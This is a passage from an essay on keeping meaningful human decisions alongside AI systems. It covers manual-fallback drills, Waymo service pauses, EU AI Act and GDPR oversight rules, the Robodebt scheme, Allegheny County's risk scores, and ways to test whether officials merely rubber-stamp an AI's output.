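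Drills show whether the target is realistic. The proposal describes a hypothetical plant that has used AI for three years to run a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them. In a drill, staff expect to stabilise the column within 15 to 30 minutes, but they take considerably longer, and a junior operator realises that she has never run the column without the AI. Because the example is hypothetical, it gives a reason to hold such drills but is not evidence of how real plants would perform.

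Under the proposal, an organisation would bring the AI back gradually after a failure. Engineers would first find the cause and check the data and the model. The AI would then only give advice, while people continued to run the process and compared its answers with their own. An organisation that restored the AI as soon as it seemed to work could repeat the mistake made at the Salem reactor, where operators restarted the plant without realising that its automatic shutdown had failed.

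### What 72 hours would cost

In the invented example, 72,000 cases would arrive during 72 hours without AI, and they would take people 12,000 hours to handle. The usual four people would be on duty for a total of 288 hours. Keeping up would take 167 trained people working at once, more than any ordinary office would keep available. The office could instead decide beforehand which cases can't wait. Nine people could handle the most serious 5 per cent as they arrived, if staff could identify those cases without the AI. The rest would wait or receive a temporary decision.

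A three-day test can make sense even though the outages on September 3 lasted hours. An organisation that discovers its AI has been giving wrong answers, or whose system has been open to attackers, could need much longer to find the cause. A fixed 72 hours makes most sense for a site that can't shut down safely or that people depend on every day, such as a hospital. An office that can postpone its decisions for a week without much harm could reasonably choose a weaker test.

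Drills cost less than a standing reserve of staff. If each clinician works without the software one day in 20 and decides half as many cases that day, the company loses 2.5 per cent of its capacity. In return, clinicians get some practice and the company learns how well they decide unaided. But drills in a live service can harm people if staff are slower or make more mistakes, so a plant or hospital would do better to start with simulations. Smith and Matthew Wansley, another legal scholar, want regulators to make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies.

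### Stopping safely instead

When people can't take over in time, the system can stop instead. Waymo would need hundreds of drivers on standby to operate its San Francisco cars manually in a blackout, so an orderly shutdown is more practical. But a car stopped in a traffic lane is not in a safe state, and Smith wants the technical standard for automated vehicles to set a minimum for what counts as a safe state. A company also needs somewhere to put the cars. In December, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to its depots in waves.

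Stopping early avoids more of the harm but cancels trips that might have gone well. Waymo told the hearing that it had not ended trips at once because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations safely. The power company had also underestimated how long the outage would last.

In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Days later, it agreed to pause service before the next storm arrived (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Pausing before the storm was safer, but it depended on a weather forecast, and substation fires can't be forecast the way storms can.

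Some services can't stop without causing harm. If the Medicare pilot suspended its reviews, patients would go without treatment. CMS could avoid this by approving requests during an outage and checking a sample afterwards. Medicare would then pay for some useless treatments, and a few patients might undergo operations they didn't need.

Shutting down an AI service also becomes harder as people come to depend on it. When Waymo suspends its cars today, passengers can still find a taxi or bus with a human driver. If driverless cars had replaced most of those drivers, a shutdown during an earthquake could leave people with no way out of the city. Smith and Wansley therefore want emergency plans to account for mass dependence on automated vehicles.

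## Do legal duties produce a real human decision?

Keeping people able to decide without an AI costs money, so many organisations will do it only if the law makes them. Most lawmakers have instead required a person to check the AI's output or hear complaints afterwards, which costs less.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act sets out a detailed duty of review for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets a public benefit. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and overrule its output, and stop it safely. Suppliers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

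An official who always reads the recommendation first can still meet these requirements. Article 14 also doesn't require that anyone be able to do the system's work after the stop button is pressed.

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a separate human route in its rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. But both start from the match the system proposed, and an explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of them to be the person operating the system. EU or national law can also waive the check for police, migration, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. A stricter rule might require that each checker see several faces without being told which one the system chose.

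Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment published that July on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed it to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market by those dates only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A bank that keeps an old credit-scoring system unchanged may therefore never come under Article 14.

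Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

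Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations have a reason to add a human signature. If a clerk confirms every loan refusal, the bank can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply. Europe's data protection authorities have rejected this argument in guidelines, which require a person with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". That test depends on the score's influence, so a clerk's signature doesn't by itself rule out Article 22.

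The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22, which EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, describes as a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council announced its negotiating position on the wider package on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament must agree its own position before talks can begin, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so the existing article remains law.

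In the United States, a White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, covers federal agencies' "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must train the people who use it and provide suitable human oversight. They must build in a fail-safe where practicable, and offer timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Those two qualifications leave agencies a lot of discretion.

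Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires more human involvement when the stakes are higher. Federal departments grade each system from level I to level IV. Systems at levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and the 2019 text also requires a backup plan in case the system is unavailable.

| Rule | Review of the AI's output | Fresh look on request | Fallback |
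|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, with power to overrule | Not in this article | A way to stop the system safely |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not required, but a real human decision falls outside the article | Yes, for contract and consent | No |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes | Yes, where appropriate | A fail-safe, where practicable |
| Canadian directive (2019) | A person makes the final decision at levels III and IV | Information on existing ways to appeal | Backup plans at levels III and IV |

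None of these rules expressly requires a person to decide before seeing the AI's answer. An appeal comes closest, if the official who hears it starts again from the evidence.

### Someone to answer for the decision

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives as one reason for regulation that it is hard to find out why an AI system made a decision. If a system refuses someone a job or a benefit, that person may be unable to tell whether the refusal was unfair. If an official is responsible for the decision, the person can ask that official about it, and a court can order the official's agency to explain or reverse it. The person can also object and supply new information, such as a page missing from the file.

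These benefits don't require officials to be more accurate than the AI across all cases. Suppose an AI refuses 500 of 1,000 requests, five of them wrongly, and 40 people appeal. At half an hour each, the appeals take 20 hours, far less than reading all 1,000 files would. But the official can correct all five errors only if the five people wrongly refused are among those who appeal.

A legal duty can also put blame on someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish, whom the EDPS cites, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, whereas the human operator of an automated system may protect the system's reputation by taking the blame. It is fair to hold an official responsible for a decision only if she had the time, information and authority to change it.

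### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 policies for a 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that these policies assume people can notice an algorithm's mistakes and overrule it in the right cases, but people mostly can't do either. The promise of oversight can then make a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can point to the human overseer when critics attack the system, and blame that person when it goes wrong.

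Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the agency adopted the system.

His doubts about people's abilities are too general, since specialists in the lung pathology trial resisted wrong advice much better than physicians in the heart-sound experiment. But this variation strengthens the case for his remedy, because an agency can't tell how well its own staff will resist wrong advice without testing them. His claim about legitimacy is harder to check, since nobody knows which systems agencies would have abandoned if they couldn't promise human oversight.

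The EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight. Two are about the technology, including the assumption that a system will always operate in the conditions its designers expected. Seven are about how people and systems work together, such as the assumptions that explanations improve oversight and that combining human and machine works better. The other three are that overseers know what to do, are able to do it, and have intentions that suit the role.

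The paper illustrates these assumptions with cases, so it doesn't show how common each problem is. In one case, a Polish system used between 2014 and 2019 sorted job seekers into three groups to determine how much help they received. Advisers at the job centres could change the result, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. Article 14 would address part of this by requiring a system that people can overrule, but the software's supplier has no control over an adviser's manager.

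An overseer's intentions are even harder to regulate. The EDPS describes a study of hiring and lending by the EU's Joint Research Centre, with 1,400 professionals. Some saw recommendations from an AI designed to reduce discrimination, and others saw recommendations from an AI that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. Even if they were making their own decisions, that did not protect the applicants.

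### Robodebt

Robodebt, which the EDPS dates to between 2016 and 2019, was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It compared the income recipients had reported with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave totals for longer periods, often a whole year. If a recipient didn't supply better evidence, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights.

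An example with a simplified benefit shows the flaw. A woman has no income for 13 fortnights and correctly claims the full benefit. She then finds a job, earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the next 13, and claims nothing. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the system calculates that the agency overpaid her by A$500 in each of the first 13 fortnights, and bills her for A$6,500 that she does not owe.

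Staff were formally responsible for checking the debts. According to the EDPS, many processed them without a proper review, because managers' targets rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy. Even a careful official would have found nothing wrong if she checked only the tax record and the arithmetic. She needed payslips or bank statements to discover the error, and under the scheme recipients had to find these themselves, sometimes years after doing the work.

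Recipients also had a right of appeal. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily learn of the ruling. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, when it faced a challenge in the Federal Court. In 2020, it promised to refund A$721 million to about 373,000 people.

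The appeal worked for the person who brought it, but Australia imposed no duty to check everyone else's case for the same error. A rule could require an agency that loses an appeal over its method to suspend that method, or to seek a binding ruling from a higher court within a fixed time.

### Officials who overruled wrong scores

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, behaved differently. They decide whether to investigate reports of suspected child abuse or neglect, and since 2016 a tool has helped them by showing a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault made the tool show wrong scores for some calls. In a 2020 paper, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared those scores with the ones the tool should have shown.

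The call workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. A strength of the study is that it examined unplanned errors in real cases, unlike most experiments on overreliance. But it covers only one county and an early tool. It also doesn't establish whether the children were safer as a result, because following a wrong score could still have led to the right decision.

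Both these officials and the Polish advisers had formal authority, so it can't explain the difference between them. The call workers also had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could form a view independent of the score. In Australia, officials would have had to get the decisive evidence from someone else, and their managers wanted more debt notices. A law that requires "human oversight" without mentioning evidence, time or targets does not distinguish between these three workplaces.

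### Telling a decision from a signature

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether an organisation complies with Article 14. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Researchers can also watch overseers at work and measure whether they notice errors and overrule the system correctly. Checklists are cheap, but an organisation may pass one even if its oversight doesn't work. Tests are expensive, need specialists, and may have to be repeated after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by testing when the checklist result is unclear.

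The AI Act also divides responsibility for automation bias awkwardly. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that suppliers must enable awareness of the bias, while employers control workloads, training and other causes of it. Employers must assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority and support, but the Act does not expressly require them to address the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that suppliers will only add a warning to the instructions. They argue that the law requires *effective* oversight, so a warning that changes nothing should not be enough.

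A violation would be difficult to prove. A person who challenges a refusal has only one file, and one decision rarely shows that an official deferred to the system. An expert could look for suspicious patterns across many decisions, including in the recorded times, but only if the organisation keeps those records and a court or regulator can obtain them.

The time spent on each case can show that a person merely signed off on a decision made by software. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that the software sorted claims for common, low-cost procedures and that the reviews took place after treatment. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, but a long review is only weak evidence that someone considered the case,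 because an official can leave a file open while doing something else.

Override rates are also ambiguous. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. Like any agreement rate, that figure doesn't show whether the officers used their own judgment. If the law set a minimum override rate, reviewers could easily meet it by changing decisions at random.

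A better test would withhold the AI's recommendation in some cases. In a hypothetical example, an agency's officials decide 400 randomly chosen cases and see the recommendation in only half of them. Experts who have seen neither the AI's answers nor the officials' then determine the correct ones, and find that the AI was wrong in 20 cases in each half.

| Result | Recommendation visible (200 cases) | Recommendation withheld (200 cases) |
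|---|---|---|
| Officials agree with the AI | 190 | 160 |
| AI's errors that officials avoid, out of 20 | 4 | 12 |
| AI's right answers that officials reject, out of 180 | 6 | 28 |
| Wrong decisions by officials | 22 | 36 |

Officials' decisions match the AI's recommendation 95 per cent of the time when they see it and 80 per cent when they don't. Seeing the recommendation raises agreement by 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Officials also make fewer wrong decisions when they see it, 22 instead of 36, but they avoid only 4 of the AI's errors, compared with 12 when they don't see it. The AI alone would have made 20 wrong decisions, slightly fewer than the officials who saw its recommendation.

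Whether this agency complies depends on the purpose of the law. If the purpose is accurate decisions, the officials add nothing. If it is an independent check on the AI, the officials could provide one, but the agency prevents this by showing them the AI's answer. A rule that requires only "effective" oversight lets the agency choose whichever measure makes it look better.

These tests also need right answers, which some decisions don't have. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. If its supplier defines fairness as inviting women at no less than 80 per cent of the men's rate, the system fails, at 75 per cent. One more invitation to a woman would make the rates equal. An employer could reasonably consider the original result fair, and a court applying discrimination law might use a different standard from both. For decisions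 like these, a regulator can still measure how much the AI influences officials, but not how many errors they catch.

Withholding a good AI's answer could harm the people whose cases are in the test. An agency can avoid most of that harm by recording the official's own decision first, then comparing it with the AI's before anyone acts. The EDPS describes a similar arrangement, where two people assess a case in parallel without knowing each other's answers. If a law required this comparison for a random sample of cases and made the agency publish the results, outsiders could also judge the value of its human decisions.
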